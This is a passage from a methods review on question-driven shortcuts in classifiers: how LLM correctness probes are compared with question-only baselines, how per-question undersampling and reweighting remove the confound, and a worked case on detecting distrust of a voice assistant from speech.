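where Q is the question's signal and M the model's. Combining an AUROC of 0.83 with one of 0.71 gives only 0.86. The second signal is useful on its own, yet subtraction would credit it with less than 0.04.

A larger gap between probe and AQE does not establish a larger model-side contribution. On ParaRel, the gap grew from 0.06 on familiar domains to 0.13 on new ones, and Seo and colleagues conclude that classifiers use model-side information more once the shortcut is weaker. Under the formula's bell-curve assumptions, however, the model's signal would need an AUROC of 0.78 to produce the first gap and 0.69 to produce the second, which would mean that the model-side contribution shrank. These figures are only illustrative, because the true scores need not follow bell curves. On Explain, the gap itself shrank, from 0.15 to 0.07.

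The subtraction can also overstate self-awareness. If LLaMA's activations represent something about the question that sBERT doesn't capture, the probe's use of it will count as self-awareness. The size of this error depends on how good the question-only classifier is.

### Stronger question-only classifiers

The simplest question-only classifiers use a single property, such as length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used prompt length as a baseline for a probe that predicts, before a language model starts writing, whether its program will pass a set of tests. On 444 tasks from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the average AUROC was 0.88 for the probe and 0.66 for prompt length.

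Question length is a weak baseline. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also tried a classifier based on which words a question contains, with more weight on rarer words. They tested it on LiveCodeBench with other language models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. For a small Qwen model built for programming, length scored 0.64, the words 0.86 and the probe 0.91. For a DeepSeek model, the words (0.83) beat the probe (0.81). If length had been the only baseline, most of the question's contribution would have been wrongly attributed to the model.

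The words explained less in mathematics, where they reached 0.64 for one Qwen model and the probe reached 0.84. Even so, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that activations reflected a problem's difficulty for people more clearly than the model's own success. They used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, which don't depend on the language model being tested. Across five model settings, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with these ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. Part of that gap may be noise, because the researchers estimated some success rates from only five attempts.

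In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a much richer summary of each question, 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI text model. They trained a classifier on these summaries for questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and compared it with a simple probe of each language model's activations. On new TriviaQA questions, the question-only classifier scored higher than the probe for five of the six language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.85 and the probe 0.80.

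On other kinds of factual question, however, the probe did better than the question-only classifier. For questions about which country a city is in, for example, Mistral 7B's probe scored 0.88 and the question-only classifier 0.71. The probe also scored higher for all six models on people's birth years and for five of the six on Olympic medals. On school mathematics problems, both were close to chance. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable sign of whether the model can answer correctly. This is plausible, but the two classifiers differed in training method as well as input. The probe used the line between the average activation for right answers and the average for wrong ones, and this method may transfer better than a fitted classifier whatever the input.

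### Comparing a model with its peers

For a fixed language model that always gives the same answer to the same question, the question alone determines both the activations before the answer and whether the answer is right. "Model-side" information therefore means information about how this particular model handles the question, which another model might not provide, rather than information that is absent from the question.

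Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this by replacing sBERT with other language models of similar size. For example, they trained probes to predict Llama's errors from the activations of Llama, Qwen or Gemma as each processed the question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its errors in mathematics no better than another model's did. On factual questions, they were clearly better for only one of the three models.

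The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on facts and 75% in mathematics. A signal that predicts Gemma's success therefore usually predicts Llama's too, even if it contains no information specific to Llama. To control for this, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. In all nine factual comparisons, a model's own activations then predicted its errors better than the best peer's did. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the distance between the best peer's AUROC and a perfect score. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

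Selecting questions on which Llama and Gemma differ probably favours the model's own probe. If a probe of Gemma relies partly on signs that Gemma will succeed, those signs give the wrong prediction for Llama on every such question. This makes the lack of an advantage in mathematics more convincing and the size of the advantage on factual questions harder to interpret.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes of the models' responses to these fragments kept about three-quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of competition math problems, and about half on Mintaka. On grade-school word problems, they fell to chance. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be familiarity with a name or topic, whereas the difficulty of a word problem depends on how its parts fit together.

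*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Researchers trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. When the answers were hidden, so that Qwen could not use its greater knowledge to check them, there was still little sign that either model had special knowledge of itself.

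Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model, and found more evidence of model-specific information. Their mathematics problems came from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model could do well by recognising the benchmark. They first checked for this shortcut by shuffling the decisions within each benchmark, which kept any advantage from recognising the benchmark but broke the link between decisions and individual problems. All six models' real decisions scored 3 to 10 F1 points higher than the shuffled ones.

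A predictor of task success can score well using only the benchmark each task comes from, so this shortcut is worth ruling out. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark yielded an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting successes, even though this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Giving all tasks the same difficulty still yielded 0.72, because some of the systems being compared were better than others.

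Yang and colleagues tested whether their models had learned only which problems are hard for language models in general. They ran the Qwen models and an unrelated model, OLMoE, 32 times each on 722 programming problems. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, a Qwen model's decisions correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. With the Qwen model's own rate held constant, its decisions correlated with OLMoE's rate at only 0.04 to 0.09. The decisions were therefore partly specific to Qwen. A model from the same family would have been a harder test than OLMoE, since it would probably share more of Qwen's strengths and weaknesses.

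### What a question-only score proves

A high question-only score proves that a classifier could do that well on the same test without any evidence from the response. It does not prove that the full model works that way, because two classifiers can reach similar scores using different evidence. In the DAIC-WOZ results, the GCN trained on participants' words scored 0.85 and the one trained on prompts scored 0.88. The first made five errors and the second four, but the combined version's score implies that they shared only one. This suggests that the first GCN was using at least some different evidence, not just reconstructing the prompts from the answers, although the numbers of errors are tiny.

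If the full model scores higher than the question-only classifier, it has some information that the classifier lacked. That information may be evidence from the response or a better summary of the question, as the gap between length and word content in programming tasks illustrates. A low question-only score is therefore weak evidence against a confound unless the question-only classifier is strong.

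No question-only score can settle the matter when the data has just one answer per question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows why by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between.

Here λ is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which both answers are to the same question. AUROC_within covers those pairs, and the second AUROC covers the rest. A score that depends only on the question always has an AUROC_within of 0.5, as in the five-question data. If each question has only one answer, no two answers share a question, so λ is 0 and differences in difficulty alone could produce any AUROC, however high.

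Even with repeated attempts, λ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The gap between a model's scores for its top two tokens, a common measure of confidence, had an AUROC of 0.80 overall but 0.58 within questions.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an even larger difference for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.95. Predictors that followed the attempt in progress scored between 0.73 and 0.75 overall, but only 0.50 to 0.54 among attempts at the same task, so they had learned little beyond task difficulty.

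Other measures do better at distinguishing right from wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong answers only between questions that the same number of other models had solved. The confidence that language models stated in words still had an average AUROC of 0.74, and the paper's own estimate, based on past experience, had 0.79. With three other models there are only four levels of difficulty, so questions at the same level may still differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to account for scores this high. A high question-only score does not show whether a measure can also distinguish right from wrong answers once difficulty is matched.

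## Per-question undersampling, step by step

A question-only score measures the shortcut but doesn't remove it. One way to remove it from the training data is to discard answers at random until every question has the same number of answers with each label. Pepino and colleagues did this in their study of distrust. The method requires only a record of which question each answer belongs to, not a theory of how questions affect speech.

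### The procedure

Write n_qH and n_qL for the number of training answers to question q with label H and with label L.

1. Split the data into training and test parts, keeping each speaker's answers on one side. The later steps change only the training part. The split comes first because splitting balanced data would upset the counts.
2. Count n_qH and n_qL for every question in the training part.
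3. Drop every *one-sided* question, which is one where either count is zero.
4. For each *mixed* question, which has answers of both labels, let m_q = min(n_qH, n_qL). Keep m_q answers of each label, chosen at random. This keeps every answer with the rarer label and a random selection of the others.
5. Train the classifier on the answers that remain, and use it to score the test answers.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Pepino and colleagues used ten.
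7. Average each test answer's scores over the repetitions.

In cross-validation, all seven steps run again for each new split of the data. If there are more than two labels, m_q is the smallest of the question's label counts, and a question that is missing even one label drops out. In the Japanese emotional speech data, where each sentence has only one emotion, step 3 would drop everything.

Research on shortcuts often uses a version that discards more data. Sagawa and colleagues cut every combination of label and confound to the size of the smallest combination in the whole training set. If one question had 1 H answer and 19 L answers, every question would shrink to one answer of each label. With a separate minimum for each question, an imbalance in one question doesn't remove answers from the others. The questions don't need to be equally common, as long as each has equal numbers of both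 labels.

### The five-question data after balancing

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all 80 answers in the five-question data as training data.

| Question | H / L before | H / L after | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 10 of 20 |
| B | 5 / 15 | 5 / 5 | 10 of 20 |
| C | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 20 of 20 |
| D | 0 / 10 | dropped | 0 of 10 |
| E | 10 / 0 | dropped | 0 of 10 |
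| All | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 40 of 80 |

The question-only rule was right for 60 of the 80 original answers. It is now right for 20 of the remaining 40, or 50%, whichever label it guesses for each question. Undersampling removed the other 40 answers, half the data. Of these, 20 were answers to D and E, and the rest were surplus H answers to A and surplus L answers to B. Question C lost no answers, so its share of the training data grew from a quarter to half.

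### Why the balance is exact

Let y be +1 for an H answer and −1 for an L answer. Let g be any function of the question alone. It could be the question's length, its topic coded as a number, or an arbitrary table that gives each question its own value. The balanced training set has N = 2 Σ m_q answers. Summing g times y over all of them, and grouping the terms by question, gives

Σᵢ g(qᵢ) yᵢ = Σ_q g(q) · (m_q − m_q) = 0.

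The mean of y is also zero, because the two labels have equal totals. The covariance of g and y in the training set is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

Cov(g, y) = 0 − ḡ · 0 = 0,

where ḡ is the mean of g. The correlation of any g that varies between questions is therefore zero too. This holds for each random draw separately, because the argument never depends on which m_q answers step 4 kept. Assigning conditions by coin toss, by contrast, makes the correlation zero only on average.

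The mutual information vanishes as well. Every remaining question has p_q = ½, and so does the training set as a whole, which gives

I(Q;Y) = 1 − Σ P(q) · h(½) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Researchers therefore don't have to work out which property of the questions predicts the label. In the version of the five-question data where length alone predicted the label, the only long question left after balancing is A, and half its answers are L, so the classifier can no longer learn that answers to long questions tend to be H.

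In the odds formula from earlier, balancing sets the factor p_q / (1 − p_q) to 1 for every remaining question, so only the response can move the prediction. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive an equivalent result on a logarithmic scale. They assume that, once the label is known, the relevant content of a text does not depend on the shortcut. A model trained on skewed data then has log-odds equal to those of the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, plus

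λ(s) = log [ P(s | H) / P(s | L) ],

where s is the value of the shortcut. Question A supplies 15 of the 40 H answers and 5 of the 40 L answers, so its λ is log 3. After balancing it supplies 5 of 20 in both cases, and λ is 0.

An experiment with images suggests that a network trained on balanced data may not learn to represent the confound. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with a strip of red or blue noise across the top of each image. When the colour was strongly linked to the label in training, the network was 71.7% accurate on images without that link, and 38.0% accurate on the worst combination of label and colour. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. The researchers could predict the colour almost perfectly from the first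 network's internal features, but no better than chance from the second's. A probe is different because it reads activations from a language model that has already been trained. Those activations will contain information about the question however we balance the probe's training data.

Some training methods disturb the balance during training. A random forest, the kind of classifier Pepino and colleagues used, combines many decision trees and normally trains each on its own random resample of the data. One tree may get six H answers and four L answers to question A, and another the reverse. These differences tend to cancel over hundreds of trees, but the exact result applies only to the forest's training set, not to each tree's resample.

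### Combinations with speaker, order and response

The proof covers only functions of the question alone. Suppose the five remaining H answers to A all came from the first half of a session and the five L answers from the second half, while the reverse was true for B. Neither the question nor the half of the session alone predicts the label in these 20 answers, but together they determine it. A classifier that could detect both, say from the wording and signs of fatigue, would have a perfect shortcut.

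A separate confound can also survive balancing. In another version of the digit experiment, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, but balanced only the colour. On images without either link, the network's accuracy was 64.7% overall and 55.5% on the worst group.

We can extend the guarantee by treating each combination as a question. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, did something similar with probes that predict whether a language model learned a made-up name in the first or second stage of fine-tuning. They suspected the probes might rely on simple properties of the activations, such as overall size, so they divided each of six such properties into bins and kept equal numbers of first-stage and second-stage names in every combination of bins. Balancing by question can be exact, but this balance is only approximate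 because the properties can still vary within a bin.

They also trained probes on a random subset of the same size, because a drop caused by having less training data could otherwise have looked like evidence of a shortcut. The balanced probes did worse than the random-subset probes at only two of the ten text positions they compared, so the six properties explained little of the probes' success.

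The finer the combinations, the more of them have only one label. With 15 bins for each of six properties, there are over 11 million possible combinations, though most never occur. In the distrust experiment described in *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech* (Gauder, Pepino and colleagues, 2021), each volunteer answered 18 questions in one condition and a different 18 in the other. Every combination of speaker and question therefore has only one label, so step 3 would drop all the data if we balanced on both.

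Balancing still lets the classifier use the question to interpret the response, which it may need to do. A long pause in a short question may be a sign of distrust, while the same pause between the two halves of a long question is ordinary. The question helps the classifier interpret the pause even though the question alone doesn't predict the label: I(Q;Y) = 0 does not imply I(Q;Y | R) = 0, where R is the response.

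### Averaging over random draws

A single draw wastes data that we could use without losing the balance. Step 4 keeps 5 of the 15 H answers to A, but any other five would balance the question equally well. The classifier therefore depends partly on which five were drawn, and with so few answers, a different draw can change many of its scores.

Repeating the draw brings back most of the discarded answers. Each H answer to A has a one-in-three chance of selection in each draw, so the chance that ten independent draws all miss it is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. On average, ten draws use 14.7 of the 15 H answers. Each training set still has five H answers and five L answers to A, so the labels stay balanced, with 50 uses of each over the ten sets. Each L answer appears in all ten sets, and each H answer appears in about three.

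More skewed questions need more draws. If a question has 1 H answer and 19 L answers, each draw keeps one of the 19, and a given L answer has a 58% chance of never appearing in ten draws. About 75 draws would reduce that chance to 1.7%. The answers to D and E can't be recovered by adding draws.

Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, worked out what averaging does to the scores of a linear classifier when one class is larger than the other. The random variation in an averaged score has variance

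a + v/K,

where K is the number of draws, v is the variance that comes from the choice of examples, and a is the rest. With ten draws, the first source of variation shrinks to a tenth and the second doesn't change. Nor does the part of the score that reflects the real difference between the classes. The derivation is heuristic and assumes very large datasets, but it closely matched simulations.

In the same analysis, adding examples to the larger class kept improving the averaged classifier but did not improve a classifier trained on a single draw, which uses only as many of them as the smaller class has. Averaging helped most when the smaller class had few examples, as is usual within a single question. Takahashi's model has one imbalance, whereas question data has many small ones, so the exact figures won't carry over, but the reason for averaging and the limit on it both do. Question A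 has only five L answers, and if they are unrepresentative, every draw will have the same problem.

The idea comes from work on class imbalance. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes EasyEnsemble, an earlier method by Liu and colleagues. It draws several random samples from the larger class, each the size of the smaller class, and combines each with the whole smaller class. It trains a group of simple classifiers on each resulting set using AdaBoost, in which each new classifier gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then combines all the predictions. Liu and colleagues introduced it to use the examples that ordinary undersampling ignores, and according to the survey it takes about as long to train as ordinary undersampling with the same number of simple classifiers. Per-question undersampling applies the same idea within each question, so the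 rarer label can be L for one question and H for another.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) kept a trained network fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to its internal features, which is essentially how a linear probe works. It fitted the classifier to ten random balanced subsets and averaged the ten sets of weights. For a linear model, this is the same as averaging the raw scores before converting them to probabilities. Decision trees have no comparable weights, so with a random forest one has to average the scores instead.

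### Balancing classes or speakers instead

Class balancing would leave the five-question data unchanged, since the labels already have equal totals. Giving every question the same number of answers would not help either, because questions A and B already have 20 each and are still skewed.

Undersampling by class can even lower accuracy on the worst group, because it discards data and may leave the shortcut in place. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports this accuracy averaged over four image and text benchmarks. The average was 73.5% without balancing. Undersampling the larger classes lowered it to 69.6%, while undersampling the larger combinations of class and confound raised it to 78.8%. Sampling the rarer class more often, which discards no examples, raised it to 76.2%.

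Schrouff and colleagues found a larger difference when they predicted whether readers had rated an Amazon review as helpful. They planted a confound by changing common words such as "the" to "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others. When they balanced only the classes, the classifier was right on 9.2% of the worst group. Balancing the label and the planted words together raised this to 39.9%, still worse than guessing. On reviews where the planted words were unrelated to helpfulness, overall accuracy was 55.8% with the first method and 58.3% with the second, so the classifier had learned little about helpfulness with either method.

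Balancing each speaker's labels fails for a similar reason. Suppose 20 speakers each answer questions A and B once. Fifteen answer A in condition H and B in condition L, and the other five do the reverse. Every speaker has one H answer and one L answer, so balancing discards nothing. But A still has 15 H answers and 5 L answers, B has 5 H and 15 L, and the question-only rule is right 75% of the time.

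Per-question undersampling fixes this but upsets the balance within speakers. It keeps each of the 15 speakers' answers with probability one-third, independently for A and B. On average, about seven speakers end up with exactly one answer, so their voices predict a label in the training data. A grouped split stops this from inflating the test score, but the classifier may still waste capacity on learning voices.

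In this small example, we can have both kinds of balance by choosing five of the 15 speakers at random and keeping both answers from each. Finding such a selection by hand is impractical with dozens of questions and missing recordings, but optimisation software can search for one. *FitAQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about exercise videos, used this approach on test material. For most videos, the right answer was that the person had performed the movement correctly, so a model could score well by always choosing it. The software had to keep every video and every answer that occurred for each question, use no video more than four times, and limit the answers that were too common for their question. The share of items with the dominant answer fell from 79.2% to 41.1%. These rules only limit the skew, so the proof does not apply to the result. Requiring equal counts for every question and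 every speaker would remove both links exactly, though the largest selection that meets these requirements may be small.

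## A worked case: detecting distrust of a voice assistant

Pepino and colleagues balanced recordings from Trust-UBA, a 2019 collection of Argentine Spanish speech. Its design is simple enough that we can calculate how much a classifier could have gained from the questions alone. The results suggest that the signs of distrust are faint when a classifier can't rely on the questions.

### Inducing trust and distrust

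Each volunteer answered two series of 18 factual questions with the help of a voice assistant. For each question, they asked the assistant aloud, typed in its answer, rated their confidence in that answer, and then typed the answer they believed. The experimenters introduced a different assistant before each series, telling volunteers that earlier users had rated one 4.9 stars out of 5 (the high-score condition, H) and the other 1.4 stars (the low-score condition, L). The order of the two conditions was random.

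The assistant's answers matched its rating. In H they were all correct, while in L it got six of the 12 difficult questions wrong. The errors had to raise doubts without being absurd so, for example, it gave the distance from Barcelona to Madrid as 1,000 km instead of 504. It always got the six easy questions right, because pilot volunteers had found mistakes on easy questions frustrating and concluded the assistant was useless. After every sixth question, the volunteers rated the assistant, saw its star rating again and explained why theirs was higher or lower.

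*A protocol for collecting speech data with varying degrees of trust* (Gauder, Gravano and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that a text-only version of this procedure changed how much people trusted the assistant. The procedure also worked with speech. Gauder and colleagues compared what 33 volunteers typed as the assistant's answer with what they typed as their own, counting only difficult questions that the assistant had answered correctly. The volunteers adopted its answer more often in H than in L.

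The label is still the experimental condition, not the speaker's distrust. Gauder and colleagues preferred it to the volunteers' own ratings because people use rating scales differently. The journal version, *Towards detecting the level of trust* (Gauder, Pepino and colleagues, 2023), describes the task as detecting the assistant's competence, a proxy for trust.

The task is hard for people too. In *Trust-UBA* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2020), ten experts in psychology listened to six recordings from each of a speaker's two series and chose the series addressed to the less trustworthy assistant. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.116, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa does not measure how often they were right.

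### How well the questions predict the condition

In a complete session, the six questions used only in L took six of that condition's 18 places. The other 12 places in L and all 18 in H went to the remaining 30 questions, which could occur in either condition. This gives:

| Questions | H | L | Best guess | Correct guesses | Kept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 shared questions | 18 | 12 | H | at least 18 | at most 24 |
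| 6 questions used only in L | 0 | 6 | L | 6 | 0 |
| All | 18 | 18 | – | at least 24 | at most 24 |

These are averages over many complete sessions, since a single session has only one recording per question. A rule that uses only the question would be right at least 24 times out of 36, or 67%. It would be more accurate if some shared questions were more common in L, because it would then predict L for those. Its AUROC would be at least 0.67, and the question would provide at least 0.19 bits of information about the condition.

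Balancing drops the six L-only questions and at least six of the 18 H recordings, so it keeps at most two-thirds of the data. The accuracy of the rule and the loss of data are linked. With two labels, the share of recordings that survives balancing is

2 × (1 − accuracy of the question-only rule).

Balancing therefore discards two more percentage points of the data for each percentage point of accuracy the rule can gain. In the five-question example, the rule was right 75% of the time and balancing kept 50% of the data.

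The shortcut is stronger when the task is to label a whole series. Every complete L series contains the six L-only questions and no H series contains any of them, so a rule that could recognise one of them would label every complete series correctly. Recognising a question is harder for a classifier that receives only a summary of each series, but the six questions make up a third of an L series. If they were unusually long, for example, they could considerably shift the series' upper quartile of pause length, whether or not the speaker distrusted the assistant.

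Experimental design can prevent some of this skew. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how 49 people spoke to three voice assistants, one helpful and two deliberately worse. They used three tasks, such as planning a trip, and paired each assistant with each task equally often, so the task reveals almost nothing about which assistant a person was using. But their classifier had to predict how people rated the experience. Counterbalancing doesn't control these ratings, because they come from the participants and can depend on the task as well as the assistant. People's moods did differ somewhat between tasks (p = 0.041).

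### From recordings to predictions

For their main experiments, Pepino and colleagues used the 50 volunteers who had come to the laboratory. The assistant sometimes failed to understand a volunteer and asked them to repeat the question. People change how they speak after such a failure, so the researchers discarded the series from that point on. They also used only the first valid recording for each question, which the volunteer made before hearing the answer, so a wrong answer could affect only later recordings.

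They then selected the speakers who still had at least 12 shared questions in each condition, which left 19 of the 50. A complete L series contains exactly 12 shared questions, so each of these speakers must have had a usable recording of all 12. In H, each could have from 12 to 18.

The 16 features came from research on how people talk to listeners who may not understand them, such as infants, foreigners and error-prone computers. People tend to slow down then, pause more and pronounce vowels more distinctly. Three features measured speaking rate and pauses, seven pitch, two energy (roughly, loudness), and four formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

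Voices differ a lot, so the researchers rescaled each feature by speaker, subtracting the speaker's average and dividing by their spread. The average gave both series equal weight even if one had more recordings. To calculate it, the researchers needed to know which recordings belonged to the same series, but not which series was H. In one version, they also rescaled the features by question.

They tested random forests on each speaker after training them on the other 18. Those 18 speakers supply 216 L recordings of shared questions, and balancing keeps at most the same number of H recordings, so each training set had at most 432 recordings. They did not balance the test data, but they left out the six L-only questions because these had no H recordings from which to calculate the averages for rescaling.

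One set of forests labelled single recordings, and another labelled whole series using the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each feature, a total of 48 numbers per series.

The exact balance described earlier holds for single recordings but not fully for series, because quartiles depend on which questions occur together. Suppose there are two long questions and two short ones. Two H series each combine a long question with a short one, while one L series has both long questions and another has both short ones. Every question occurs once in H and once in L, yet a classifier could recognise the H series by their mixture of lengths. Pepino and colleagues had many more questions per series, which makes a perfect pattern like this unlikely, and rescaling by question would weaken any pattern that remained.

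### Single recordings

Accuracy improved with each kind of rescaling, but it stayed near 50% for single recordings.

| Features | Single recordings | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Rescaled by speaker | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Rescaled by speaker and question | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Even the best single-recording score, 0.55, may be no better than chance. In the test set, each speaker has 12 L recordings and 12 to 18 H recordings of the shared questions, so a program that labelled everything H would score between 0.50 and 0.60.

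A classifier trained on balanced data has no reason to favour H. If it had learned nothing and guessed each label half the time, it would score 50% whatever the proportions in the test data. But it may happen to favour one label anyway. Suppose 60% of the test recordings were H and an uninformed classifier labelled three-quarters of them H. Its accuracy would be

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Averaging the accuracy on H recordings and the accuracy on L recordings would remove this ambiguity, because any uninformed classifier would then have an expected score of 50%. Gauder and colleagues call the single-recording results, including the 0.55, close to random and suggest that a few seconds of speech may not be enough.

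### Whole series

The chance level is clearer for whole series because each speaker contributes one H series and one L series. An accuracy of 0.76 means the classifier labelled 29 of the 38 series correctly. The journal version and a 2025 conference summary by Gauder, Pepino and colleagues, *Detección del nivel de confianza en las habilidades de un asistente virtual*, give the same figure.

The improvement over single recordings is plausible even if each recording contains very little evidence. If the single-recording accuracy of 0.55 reflected a real signal, and each recording carried equally weak, independent evidence with normally distributed noise, averaging 12 to 18 recordings would raise accuracy to about 0.67 to 0.70. The observed 0.76 is higher, but the difference amounts to only two or three more series classified correctly.

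The evidence is weaker than 38 test cases would suggest. After rescaling by speaker, a feature that is high in one of a speaker's series tends to be low in the other, so a classifier that gets one right will usually get the other right too. The results are closer to 19 independent cases. Random guessing would get at least 14 of 19 speakers right about 3% of the time, and at least 15 right about 1% of the time. The classifier probably did detect something, but replacing a few of the speakers could have changed the result considerably.

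Gauder and colleagues point out that accuracy moves by 2.6 percentage points whenever one series crosses the threshold, even if its score has barely changed. For this reason they also report the normalised cross-entropy,

−(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ,

where N is the number of test series and pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label for series i. Lower is better, and a classifier that always says 50% scores 1. The series classifier scored 0.828, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 0.56 on average (a geometric mean). Its 95% confidence interval, which the researchers calculated by resampling speakers, did not include 1. So the classifier was better than chance but rarely confident and correct.

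They also checked for a confound that balancing the questions would not remove. Twelve of the 19 speakers had done the L series first, so a classifier that could detect tiredness or boredom might have learned to label the later series H. Labeling by order alone would have been right for 24 of the 38 series, or 63%. If the classifier had relied on order, it should have done better on those 12 speakers than on the other seven, but it averaged 0.574 for the 12 and 0.588 for the seven. This is reassuring, though 19 speakers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

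The researchers then removed features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most improved cross-entropy. The best set had three features: syllable rate including pauses, median pitch, and the slope of the pitch at the end. With these, cross-entropy fell to 0.68, while accuracy stayed at 0.76. Both papers describe this as a 38% improvement, but a fall from 0.828 to 0.68 is about 18%.

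The estimate of 0.68 is too optimistic for new speakers, because the researchers chose the features using the same 19 speakers on whom they reported the result. They compared 130 feature sets in going from 16 features to three, and with only 38 series, some sets will look good by luck. The confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.92 does not account for this search. A fair estimate would require repeating the selection for each test speaker using only the other 18, or testing the three features on speakers whose data were not used to choose them.

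The features only partly support the idea that people talk to an unreliable assistant as they would to an infant or a foreigner. The five speakers whose syllable rate changed most all spoke more slowly in L, as expected. But of the five whose pitch changed most, four had a lower pitch in L, while the research on error-prone computers had predicted a higher one. A classifier can work even if the theory is wrong, but the mismatch makes it less clear what this one detected.

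### Failure on other speakers

Gauder and colleagues tried the series classifier on people whom the 12-question rule had excluded but who had at least six usable questions per series. Twelve were laboratory volunteers, and 11 had taken part over the internet. The cross-entropy was 1.033 for the laboratory group and 0.99 for the internet group, no better than always predicting 50%. Training new classifiers on these groups didn't help.

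The internet recordings were harder to use because people had different microphones and more background noise, and were probably more distracted. One took an overnight break between the two series. These problems can't explain the failure on the 12 laboratory volunteers, who used the same equipment as the original 19.

Having fewer questions explains at most part of it. When the researchers kept only the first six questions in each of the original speakers' test series, cross-entropy rose from 0.828 to 0.885, which was still better than chance.

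A more likely explanation is that the experiment had not made the 12 volunteers distrust the assistant. On a scale of 1 to 5, the original 19 rated the H assistant an average of 0.84 points higher than the L assistant, but for the 12 the difference was only 0.07. If they trusted both assistants about equally, there was no distrust for the classifier to detect in their speech. Among the original 19, the classifier also tended to assign higher probabilities to the correct labels for people whose ratings of the two assistants differed more (a correlation of 0.46, p = 0.049).

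That correlation is barely significant. Pepino and colleagues had earlier reported a correlation of 0.43 with a p-value below 0.008, but with 19 speakers the p-value would be about 0.07. It would be about 0.007 with 38 data points, so they may have counted each speaker twice. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the classifier works only on people who really distrust the assistant or learned peculiarities of the 19 speakers.

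Even a classifier that worked on everyone would not be ready for use, because rescaling by speaker requires recordings of the same person with both a reliable and an unreliable assistant, which a real assistant would not normally have. Pepino and colleagues suggested rescaling with a few separate H recordings from each person instead, and using different questions for training and testing, but they doubted that there was enough data for this.

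### The missing comparison

Neither Pepino and colleagues nor Gauder and colleagues, in the 2021 preprint, report results without balancing. We can calculate the strength of the shortcut from the design, at least 67% for single recordings, but not how much these classifiers would have used it. Features such as pitch range may reveal little about which question someone is asking, and rescaling by question would have removed many of the clues. Without balancing, the classifier could have scored about 0.76 on whole series, or well above it.

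The classifier's failure on the 12 laboratory volunteers is indirect evidence that the 76% did not come from the questions. Those volunteers had the same questions under the same design, so a classifier that relied on question identity should have kept some of its advantage. The evidence is weak because their series were shorter and may have contained a different mix of shared questions.

Ferrer, Gravano and colleagues (2022) published the recordings, transcripts and records of each session in *Trust-UBA*, so anyone can now make the direct comparison. They would train one classifier on balanced data and another on the same number of recordings chosen at random from all 36 questions, then test both on complete series that include the L-only questions. The features should not be rescaled by question, since that could hide the shortcut. If the second classifier did much better than the first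 on these series but no better on test data with balanced questions, the difference would show how much it had relied on the questions.

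## Other ways to remove the question's influence

Undersampling discards half of the five-question data, which is a lot to lose from a small study. Researchers can instead change how much each answer counts, adjust the features, compare answers only within a question, or collect the data so that it isn't skewed. They can also hide the question from the classifier, though this is the least reliable option.

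### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every answer to a mixed question but makes answers with the rarer label count for more in training. An answer to question q with label y gets the weight

w = n_q / (2 · n_qy),

where n_q is the number of training answers to the question and n_qy is the number of those with label y. For question A, each of the 15 H answers gets a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67, and each of the five L answers gets 2. Both labels then have a total weight of 10. The proof for undersampling carries over: in the weighted data, no function of the question alone correlates with the label. Questions D and E still drop out, since no weight can make up for a label that has no answers.

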